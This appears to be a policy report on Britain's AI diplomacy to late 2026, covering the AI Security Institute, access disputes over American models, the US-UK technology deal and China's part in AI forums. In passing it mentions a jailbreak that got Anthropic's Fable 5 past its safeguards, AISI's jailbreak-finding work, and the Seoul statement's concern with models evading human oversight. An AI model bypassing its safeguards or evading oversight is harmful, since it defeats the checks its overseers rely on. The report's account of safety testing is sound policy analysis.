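DSIT's research plans give AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. With inflation, that is a gradual cut in real terms, and companies in the field pay far more than the civil service. AISI is still the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan (2026) cites in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

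AISI did change who it worked with. Working with other parts of government, its criminal misuse team wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, put them to a range of models, and used another model to grade how much help they gave. AISI also ran crisis exercises with national security partners. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. His appointment appeared to "cement" the focus on national security, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 the job went to Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who had helped set up AISI under Sunak (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)).

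Beaumont wrote approvingly that AISI had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". That is hard to reconcile with the claim by the minister, Kyle, that nothing would change. The research stayed mostly the same, but the remit did change.

Putting AISI on a statutory footing would have been a bigger change, but it never happened. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung expected the government to do this, and called it critical to giving the institute "the power and independence required" for its job. It depended on the AI bill, which ministers delayed. Two years later AISI still had no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

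### The American institute

The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, four months after Britain. Some in Congress had wanted to drop "safety" before Trump returned to office. A bipartisan bill for a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" got through committee in 2024, according to Axios.

The two governments gave rather different reasons. Kyle presented security as the serious core of AI safety. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, a category that does not obviously include loss of control. It also told CAISI to compare American models with those of foreign adversaries, and to oppose burdensome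 foreign regulation of American technology. AISI has no equivalent task, and British rules could be among those CAISI is meant to oppose.

The British and American institutes were working together before either changed its name. They signed an agreement in April 2024 to make their testing "interoperable" and had run several joint exercises by that November. The technology deal of September 2025 included both institutes.

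In 2026 Washington moved back towards the kind of testing AISI had been doing all along. That May it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first. This makes it hard to argue that Britain gave up its own programme to copy the American one. Both institutes came to focus on testing for security threats, but AISI kept its alignment research and CAISI took on promoting American industry.

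Other countries seem to have got used to the new vocabulary. They refused a joint British and American proposal to rename the international network of AI institutes, but by December 2025 its members had settled on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

### Access to American models in 2026

Closer ties with Washington should have helped AISI most in getting access to American models. In the spring of 2026 this seemed to be working, because AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Events between June and October make that benefit look much less secure.

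Anthropic believed that the American order of 12 June, which barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, followed the discovery of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or trick it into bypassing its safeguards (The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026)). Finding jailbreaks is one of the things AISI does best, and it had already found several for Anthropic and OpenAI. The order still covered foreign governments. Washington began to relax it two weeks later, first for "trusted" American firms rather than for allies (South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026)).

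The White House kept some control over access after the order ended. Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners who could use their most capable cybersecurity models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which drew on a CNBC report. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that it was the first Anthropic model AISI had not tested before release, although similar American organisations had received it. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access.

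Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September, Kelly reported. Burnham announced his AI defence partnership with Washington the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked AISI to wait for the American review, and that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

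That reason makes some sense. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet patched their software, so a government will want access first. But AISI exists partly to find such dangers early, and an ally that must wait for the American review has less time to protect its own systems before the public release.

Washington backed down 17 days after Politico's story. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). According to the Telegraph, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the United States, and he gave some credit to a recent summit that King Charles had hosted for ministers and technology executives.

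This is the best evidence that alignment with Washington helps. In June, Britain got nothing until Washington lifted the ban for everybody. In October, it quickly got a decision about its own institute after a minister asked. A government on bad terms with the White House might have waited much longer. But American officials had described the hold as a matter of who tests first, so it might have ended anyway. The companies also had their own reasons to want AISI's testers back.

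Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was right to be careful, because Britain had signed the technology deal and still lost access twice in four months. Alignment seems to give Britain a hearing when something goes wrong, which is worth having, but it does not prevent further interruptions.

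A law requiring companies to submit their models for testing would help only up to a point. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not force an American company to defy an American order, and the company might simply delay its British launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest AISI depend less on early access. They want it to support British testing firms, build on Inspect (its free testing software, which evaluators in the United States already use), and do more research on verification, meaning ways to check what AI developers and systems are doing.

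### Whether China can work with a security institute

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think AISI could be an honest broker on highly technical questions, because it has talented staff and "is not a product of either AI superpower". It is doubtful that Beijing would see AISI that way, and the renaming probably made Beijing less likely to.

The 2023 founding plan proposed that AISI share its findings, when it could do so safely, with other countries where companies would release advanced models. It also suggested that the institute might be a "trusted intermediary" between developers and governments. In his written statement of February 2025, Kyle said AISI would share its research "with our allies", and he wanted "the democratic world" to rally together to maintain its leadership in AI. China had been outside the testing agreement since Bletchley, so the statement did not take away any role it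 had held, but a Chinese official comparing the two documents would notice the narrower wording.

According to its research agenda, AISI concentrates on sharing its findings with the rest of the British government, the US government and national security partners. The newer agreements AISI has publicised are with friendly countries, and include a partnership with Australia's institute and a joint statement with Germany (AISI). Beaumont named four developers as collaborators: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere.

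Kyle told Onwurah that he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He did not name China, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry with a cheap and capable open model a month before. In his statement to Parliament, he said that American companies had led the way in taking security seriously, but that Britain needed to scrutinise every model, whatever its country of origin. The instruction is good evidence that the government wanted AISI to test Chinese models, but it does not show how many AISI has tested. Beaumont gave the total number of models tested without listing them. AISI has a strong reason to test Chinese models, because Chinese companies make many of the best open models, and AISI reported in December 2025 that the best open models were only four to eight months behind the closed ones.

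Testing of this kind could even make contact with China harder. If AISI publishes a poor result for a Chinese model, Beijing may well see an American ally trying to discredit a competitor, especially since CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security. AISI could reduce this suspicion by running the same published tests on American and Chinese models and reporting the results in the same way.

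Security bodies from rival countries can work together. In the 1990s American nuclear weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts exchanged methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, work that only people with weapons expertise could do well. Accusations of Chinese spying in the United States ended the programme within a few years. AISI's ties to defence and intelligence would not rule out a similar exchange on AI, and might make AISI a more useful partner on verification. Those ties would also give opponents of the exchange an easy target, whether in London, Washington or Beijing.

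For now, AISI's clearest link to Chinese experts is the International AI Safety Report, for which it provides the secretariat. AISI took on that job in 2023 and kept it after the name change.

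## What the 2025 technology deal with the United States committed Britain to

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Donald Trump's state visit. The agreement named agencies and set a timetable, whereas other governments had to interpret Britain's earlier gestures of refusing to sign in Paris and renaming AISI. Starmer called the deal a "generational step change" in relations, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. Washington suspended it less than three months after the signing.

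### The AI provisions

In the text of the deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the two governments say they "intend to collaborate" in "focus areas", but almost never say they "will" do anything.

The most detailed AI provisions are about joint research. Science agencies, including the US Department of Energy and Britain's main research funder, UKRI, would set up "flagship" programmes using AI in biotechnology, medicine and fusion energy. They would build shared models and datasets, look for joint funding, and give researchers time on publicly funded computers through each country's existing selection process. They would work together on automated laboratories. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for missions to the Moon and Mars.

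In the deal's only line on policy, the two governments said they would advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and support the adoption of American and British AI, but they did not define "pro-innovation". The provision was too vague for Labour's delayed AI bill to breach. American officials, or any British minister who wanted to drop the bill, could still have quoted the provision against it.

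Under the memorandum, the two governments would promote both countries' AI exports, "to offer the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". Most of the leading products in that stack are American, so in practice Britain would mainly have been helping to sell American goods. Washington did not promise in return that Britain could always buy them, so Lutnick's June 2026 ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models did not breach the memorandum.

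AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, would work "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They would develop best practices for measuring models and setting standards, study what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. Much of this was already happening under their April 2024 agreement, which the memorandum left in place. The governments did not mention research on keeping AI under human control, or give AISI any right to test American models before release.

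A separate part of the memorandum covers research security, the protection of laboratories and universities from theft and hostile interference. The governments would share threat analysis, help universities protect themselves, and lead "allies and partners to adopt similarly rigorous practices". They also planned to work together to shape global standards for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Britain agreed to help Washington influence other countries on research security and 6G, but not on AI safety.

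### Legal force and the missing working group

The memorandum is non-binding and commits neither government to spend money. Either can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, a briefing published the day after the signing, that the memorandum did not require either government to change its laws, policies or trade rules in any specific way.

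Under section III, the memorandum takes effect "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a May 2025 trade agreement in which the United States agreed to lower some of its new tariffs on British goods. This made cooperation on AI and quantum computing depend on a trade negotiation that also covered beef and steel. The governments did not define "substantive progress" or name anyone to judge it.

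The two governments' timetable also depended on the memorandum becoming operative. Within six months of that date, they intended to set up a working group of ministers to choose priorities and oversee the joint projects. They also planned to hold a formal review within twelve months and every year after that. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated this plan to an MP in October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2025).

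The working group probably never met. When asked about its membership in April 2026, Narayan mentioned "regular discussions" and a recent meeting on quantum technology in London (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). An MP asked again the next month, and the reply of 5 June referred to "ministerial-level discussions" (UK Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). Neither reply said that the group existed. The governments may not technically have missed a deadline, because the six months would not have begun if the memorandum never took effect.

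### Whether the deal was aimed at China

The memorandum does not mention China. It sets no limit on Chinese investment in Britain or on British use of Chinese chips and models, and has no provision about whom Britain may invite to a summit or what it may sign with Beijing. The only country the governments single out as a problem is Russia, whose nuclear fuel they want to stop depending on by the end of 2028, so they were evidently willing to name an adversary when they had a specific aim.

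Lawyers at Hogan Lovells thought China was nevertheless a large part of the reason for the deal. They noted that people see China as a threat to Western leadership in all the priority fields, and that references to security and defence were "peppered throughout the document". They thought the plans for common standards and security rules were largely meant to shape the future of technology in ways that "could be seen as helping the U.S. and UK to outpace China". These plans might restrict some Chinese companies in both markets.

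The nuclear and quantum sections support this reading best. In the nuclear section, the governments want to "beat strategic competitors to market dominance", though in nuclear exports that could mean Russia as easily as China. In the quantum section, they want to be first to reach a real quantum advantage. The 6G passage also supports this reading, given Britain's earlier decision to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks.

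The AI section gives less support to Hogan Lovells's reading of the motive. The word "defense" appears four times in the memorandum but never in that section, which mostly covers research, adoption and exports and refers once to "our collective security". The choice of AI, quantum computing and nuclear power as priorities is also weak evidence, since a government that cared only about growth might well have picked them too. Hogan Lovells is probably right about the motive, at least on the American side, but the memorandum does not restrict Chinese companies.

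The trade agreement behind the technology deal goes further. In May 2025, Britain and the United States agreed to cooperate on investment security, export controls and the security of technology suppliers, according to the *Fact Sheet* from the Office of the US Trade Representative. Governments use these tools to keep Chinese companies out of sensitive markets. China's foreign ministry objected at the time, telling the Financial Times that cooperation between two states should not be at the expense of a third.

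### £31 billion, £150 billion and £250 billion

The published totals for the deal differ because they count different things:

- **£31 billion** is what technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave, pledged alongside the deal, mostly for data centres and other AI infrastructure. Reuters' figure of $40 billion is roughly the same sum in dollars.
- **£150 billion** is all the American investment in Britain that the government announced around the state visit, in any industry. The investment firm Blackstone accounted for £90 billion of it, spread over a decade.
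- **£250 billion** is investment in both directions, so it includes money that British companies planned to spend in the United States.

Chatham House attributed the £150 billion to the technology deal, which makes the deal look almost five times as large as the £31 billion in technology pledges. Hogan Lovells pointed out that even these company pledges "do not form part of the deal itself", so neither government was responsible for them if a company withdrew.

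Ministers were willing to blur this distinction. When an MP asked in October 2025 what the deal's research projects would be worth over the next year, Narayan's reply began with the "over £31 billion" of investments and partnerships, according to Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2025).

Kirkwood wrote in October 2026 that companies had abandoned some of their investment pledges, citing a Guardian report from April that OpenAI had pulled out. She added that the public largely opposed the new data centres on which the deal depended. It is hard to say how much of the remaining investment resulted from the deal, because large data centres take a long time to plan and companies may have waited until the state visit to announce decisions they had already made.

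### The American pause

British officials confirmed on 16 December 2025 that Washington had paused the deal, according to ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025), which reprints a Reuters report. The New York Times, which first reported the pause, described American frustration with Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food safety restrictions.

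The tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with global revenues above £500 million from those services and more than £25 million from British users, so most of the money comes from American firms. City AM reported that the tax raises about £800 million a year and that the chancellor had confirmed in her Budget, shortly before the pause, that she would keep the tax.

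The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, and the regulator, Ofcom, had been able to enforce those duties since March 2025, according to TechInformed. Britain had agreed in the trade deal to remove a 20% tariff on American beef within a quota, but ministers insisted they had not lowered British food standards to do so.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, justified the pause under section III. He wrote that the United States hoped to resume work "once the UK has made substantial progress in implementing its commitments" under the trade deal, according to China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025).

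That reading of section III is generous to Washington. The condition is progress on the trade deal, not progress by Britain alone, and talks on steel had stalled too. Britain had also never promised to drop the digital services tax. In its fact sheet that May, USTR had complained that Britain was "unwilling to agree to fully address" the tax. The Americans could answer that the same document left digital trade for later negotiation, so the trade deal was unfinished until the two sides settled it. The wording of section III allows either reading, which helped whichever government needed the deal less.

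A British official called the pause "hardball negotiating" and told City AM, "We'll stand our ground". Starmer's spokesman said the two sides were still in "active conversations".

### Tariff threats and the deal's status in December 2026

Those conversations went on for most of 2026. In February Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the Lords, said that the government wanted to resume work on the deal "as quickly as we can" (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). The Financial Times reported the same month that talks had restarted, but in July Chatham House still described the deal as "reportedly, on ice".

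Trump meanwhile put more pressure on Britain to drop the tax. In April he threatened Britain with a "big tariff", and in June he threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax, according to *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), an article for the campaign group Tax Justice UK. In August his administration warned that the threat was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). Officials told Politico, however, that Britain would give up the tax only when a "global solution", which governments have been trying to agree on for years, was ready to replace it.

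In September, a year after Britain signed a deal that critics saw as tying it to Washington, Trump's trade envoy complained that London was choosing "Brussels over America" (Euronews, *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'*, 2026).

By late October the deal had "tentatively returned to the negotiating table", in Kirkwood's words, but it was only partly revived, and the governments still disagreed about the tax and online safety. Neither seems to have announced a full restart by early December. The tax was still in force on 4 December, when Sarkar (2026), in *Auntie Beeb’s After Big Tech’s Billions. Uncle Sam’s After Revenge*, wrote that Britain had so far escaped the 100% tariff. She also described a new dispute over a plan, which Burnham's government was considering, to make everyone who watches a streaming service pay the BBC licence fee. The US State Department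 said it was "concerned" by the plan.

By December 2026, neither government had cancelled the deal, but there was little sign that they were carrying it out as a whole. Burnham had abolished the British department that was supposed to run much of it and split its work between two other departments and the Cabinet Office, according to the government's page on the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

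### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Britain also joined two American-led agreements on AI supply chains, and both have more to do with China than the technology deal does.

Britain was among the first countries to sign Pax Silica, joining the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and Singapore in Washington in December 2025, according to Particle's *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* dates the signing to 12 December and describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. Four days later, British officials confirmed that Washington had paused the technology deal amid the dispute over tax and food, even though Britain had sided with the United States on supply chains.

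The *Pax Silica Declaration* doesn't name China either, but it is much easier to see whom the signatories had in mind. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and act against "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices", which are standard Western complaints about Chinese industry. They also plan to work together to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control".

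Pax Silica is still a loose commitment. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan as members by the summer of 2026, and notes that critics find the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

In November 2026 a smaller group of members, the United States and nine others, went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the nine as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that they agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared task "amid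 competition with China". Burnham had been prime minister for about four months, so Britain continued to take part in these groupings after Starmer left office.

Beijing's objection appeared on 25 November in Science and Technology Daily, the official newspaper of the science ministry, which had sent Wu Zhaohui to Bletchley. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security and of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". It argued that excluding China would raise costs and slow innovation, and that the signatories' own companies would lose markets.

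They aimed this complaint at Washington and did not mention Britain. It also applies to Singapore, India, Qatar and the Emirates, which all do a lot of business with China and presumably expect to continue. If signing rules a country out as a go-between, then Singapore is ruled out too, though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had suggested it for that role.

After discussing supply chains, the commentary said that AI governance "cannot be defined and limited by a few countries". That line should worry London more than the rest, because Burnham wants to lead on governance at the G20 and Britain is one of the countries being criticised.

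### What Britain got

The technology deal committed Britain to very little. Britain could still keep its tax, enforce its online safety rules and seek similar partners elsewhere. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, proposed a technology partnership with the EU similar to the American one (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). By November, industry had welcomed proposals for a UK–EU digital partnership covering AI and cybersecurity (Shepherd, 2026, *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*).

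The deal gave Washington one more thing to withhold during the trade dispute. But the tariff threats put more pressure on Britain, and Trump also made them against countries that had no such deal. Britain would probably have faced most of the same demands if it had never signed.

Britain's gains from the deal are harder to identify. The company pledges were real, at least at first, and Starmer got some political benefit from a state visit accompanied by a large investment figure. But most of the cooperation that went ahead in 2026 happened outside the deal. The defence partnership that Burnham announced in September joins the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Pentagon's digital and AI office, to work on systems that both armed forces can use at sea and in the air (Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026)). AISI regained its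 early access to American models after lobbying by a minister, rather than through the working group that was supposed to manage such cooperation.

Mandelson had wanted a technology alliance on the scale of the Polaris agreement, but Britain got a statement of intent that Washington could suspend over unrelated disputes. The deal left Britain free to invite China to any event, so it is weaker evidence for Britain's critics than they tend to assume. The San Francisco Declaration, which Britain signed about two weeks before Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, would give a Chinese official better evidence that Britain had taken a side.

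## Whether China stayed in the forums Britain founded or runs

China is missing from some of the work of the AI forums that Britain founded or runs, but in every case it had refused to sign or the allies had left it out by November 2024. Since then it has signed two summit declarations, kept an expert on the panel of the International AI Safety Report, and held official talks on AI with Britain in two successive years. Critics of Britain's alignment would instead expect China to have taken less part from 2025 on.

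| Forum | Host | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Britain | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley testing agreement, 2 November 2023 | Britain | Joined | Not a party | Joined |
| Seoul leaders' session, 21 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Signed | Not invited | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' meeting, 22 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
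| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea, with Britain and three others | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Network of AI institutes, San Francisco, November 2024 | United States | Member | Not a member | Member, and coordinator since December 2025 |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | France, with India | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | India | Signed | Signed | Signed |
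| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | AISI and the Canadian institute Mila, as secretariat | No nominee on the panel | Nominee on the panel | Nominee on the panel |

### Seoul, May 2024

Britain co-hosted the second summit with South Korea, so it is the closest comparison to Bletchley. The organisers used the same invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. China did not take part in the leaders' session, which Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired by video on 21 May.

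China did attend the ministers' sessions the next day. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, includes it among the governments there. British officials said China had sent people from government, universities, civil society and leading companies, who joined the discussions on safety.

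China did not sign the ministers' statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the signatories, 27 countries and the European Union, in its notes. In a separate paragraph, the government looked forward to "continued engagement" with China. It did not explain why China had not signed, and Beijing does not seem to have explained either.

One possible reason is that the Seoul statement went slightly further than the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories named two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous: helping non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They also agreed to develop proposals on where the thresholds should lie, which was a step towards acting on the problem, though far from a binding limit. Brazil and Ireland had also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Seoul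 list, so a country's absence was not necessarily a protest.

Timing may matter as much as the wording. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, Matt Clifford doubted that China would have accepted even the Bletchley text.

In one gain at Seoul, the Beijing company Zhipu AI was among the 16 firms that signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. The firms promised to publish how they would measure and manage the risks of their most capable models. No Chinese company had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley. Washington put Zhipu on its export blacklist the following January.

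That September, about two months after Keir Starmer became prime minister, South Korea held a separate summit on military AI, co-hosted by Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore. China attended but declined to endorse the guidelines, as did about 30 other governments that had sent representatives, according to DW. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) attributed China's refusal to "strategic reasons" and noted that India and Israel did not sign either. This was the second time in four months that China attended a meeting Britain co-hosted but did not sign.

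### The network of AI institutes

China was never a member of the international network of AI institutes. The network began at the Seoul leaders' session, to which China was not invited. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (South Korea's presidential office, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The same countries and the EU had joined the testing agreement on the second day at Bletchley, and the leaders referred to that session in their opening paragraph. China's exclusion therefore goes back to how Britain organised its own summit in 2023.

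This is awkward for Britain because the governments at Bletchley, including China's, had resolved in the Declaration to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. DigiChina quotes that phrase and describes China as "conspicuously absent" from the network's first meeting.

The US Commerce Department convened that meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed its founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Since the United States was the host and Joe Biden was still president, China's absence is very weak evidence of how it regarded Britain.

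China also had no national counterpart to send in November 2024, which was a practical obstacle. It set one up early in 2025. The network still had the same ten members, without China, in December 2025, when it dropped "safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's interim director, said at the time that because companies develop advanced AI globally, "our approach to evaluating them has to be global too".

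Britain's alignment with Washington could have done harm here after 2025 by preventing an improvement rather than causing a loss. A more independent Britain might have used its role as coordinator to propose admitting the new Chinese institute, or at least inviting it to observe. Nobody seems to have proposed either in public. The United States, which had told its own institute to assess the AI of foreign adversaries, would probably have objected anyway.

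The network has since met again in Seoul and published a document on good practice in testing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces the document. It is public, so Chinese researchers can read it, but they did not help write it.

### Paris and New Delhi

China was clearly happy to stay in the summit series that Britain had started. It signed the Paris summit statement, which Britain and the United States declined to sign. It also sent a vice-premier to Paris, a more senior figure than the vice-minister it had sent to Bletchley. Afterwards its ambassador in Seoul, Dai Bing, called China an "active advocate and practitioner of global AI governance" in a post that Lokmat Times quoted.

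A year later, Britain, China and the United States all signed the New Delhi Declaration, which came out of India's summit of 16 to 20 February 2026. ThePrint (2026) lists them, along with Russia, among 88 countries that endorsed it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations, so ThePrint's total probably counts the organisations as countries.

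New Delhi was the first summit since Bletchley to produce a text that both the United States and China endorsed. China had not endorsed the Seoul text, and the Trump administration had refused the Paris text a year before New Delhi. India therefore repeated the most admired part of Britain's achievement, despite having a disputed border with China and no treaty alliance with the United States. Its success shows that bringing the two powers together did not require a special British talent.

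In the New Delhi text, the governments called for secure, trustworthy and robust AI and listed some voluntary initiatives, but made no concrete commitments. India's success suggests that many hosts can get both the United States and China to sign such a declaration if they keep it general enough. Britain's deputy prime minister led the British delegation, as Baroness Lloyd told the Lords the following month, but there is no sign that Britain did much to persuade either country to sign.

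### The International AI Safety Report

The report that governments commissioned at Bletchley is the best evidence that Britain can still bring Chinese experts into a shared project. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

More than 30 people write the report, and Yoshua Bengio, as chair, has final responsibility for it. They summarise published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them, but they don't recommend policies. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies then reviews a full draft, as do senior scientists, companies and civil society groups. The writers decide which comments to accept.

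AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, the AI institute in Quebec where Bengio works. The list of contributors names nine AISI staff and five from Mila, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote a foreword, as did Bengio and an Indian minister. Britain pays for and organises much of the work but doesn't control what the scientists write, which is probably the closest it has come to being an honest broker.

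Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries, including China, that nominated members of the panel, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The usual description, "more than thirty governments", slightly overstates the number. For the first edition, China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the UK government's list of members. The 2026 edition also had two senior advisers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, and a writer from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

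The industry reviewers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, and firms from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese companies. The report therefore connects Britain with Chinese scientists and a Chinese government nominee much better than with the people who build Chinese models.

The United States is missing from the 2026 panel. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version. The Commerce Department, which was named in the first edition, did not respond when a reporter asked why it had dropped out. The withdrawal may have had nothing to do with Britain or the report's contents, since the United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization around the same time.

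In the one international AI forum that Britain helps to run day to day and that both powers had joined, China stayed and the United States left. This is close to the opposite of what critics of Britain's alignment would predict. It doesn't help the case for alignment either, because Washington declined to back AISI's main international project a year after Britain had sided with it in Paris and renamed AISI.

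China's place on the panel is a limited commitment. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and the report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Beijing gives up nothing by nominating a scientist, and it learns what Western experts are worried about. It had also promised in 2023 to take part, and keeping such a promise takes less trust than making a new one. Still, China stayed even though the American departure and the word "security" in the secretariat's new name each gave it an easy excuse to leave.

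Britain's role is also temporary, because it agreed with the other countries to provide the secretariat only until they settle on "a suitable long-term international home", according to AISI's page for the first edition. The UN now has its own scientific panel on AI, and Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to the newest risks partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. If governments moved the report to the UN, as China might well prefer, Britain would lose its most useful link to Chinese experts even though no one had rejected its role.

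### Official talks between London and Beijing

Direct contact on AI became more formal after Britain's choices of early 2025. That January, the Treasury minister Spencer Livermore answered a question on AI governance left over from a Lords debate about economic talks with China. In *FST letter on AI governance* (Livermore, 2025), he listed AISI's links with other institutes, the Bletchley Declaration, the G7, the G20, the UN and a Council of Europe treaty, but no channel to Beijing. When an MP asked about cooperation with China on AI that March, a Foreign Office minister cited a new clean energy partnership, but on AI she began with China's attendance at Bletchley (UK Parliament).

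On 20 May 2025, three months after the Paris summit, officials held a China–UK AI Dialogue in Beijing. Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms control department at China's foreign ministry, chaired it with Chris Jones, the Foreign Office's director of technology and analysis. They agreed to pursue practical cooperation on the "healthy and safe development" of AI, according to *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (Sun, 2025), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. It may have been the first such meeting.

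The same two men chaired another round exactly a year later, which officials from China's planning agency and science ministry attended. The two sides agreed to deepen cooperation on governing and developing AI, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). The talks are between senior officials rather than ministers, and neither round produced an agreement with specific terms. But China would hardly have held the second round if it had given up on Britain as a partner on AI.

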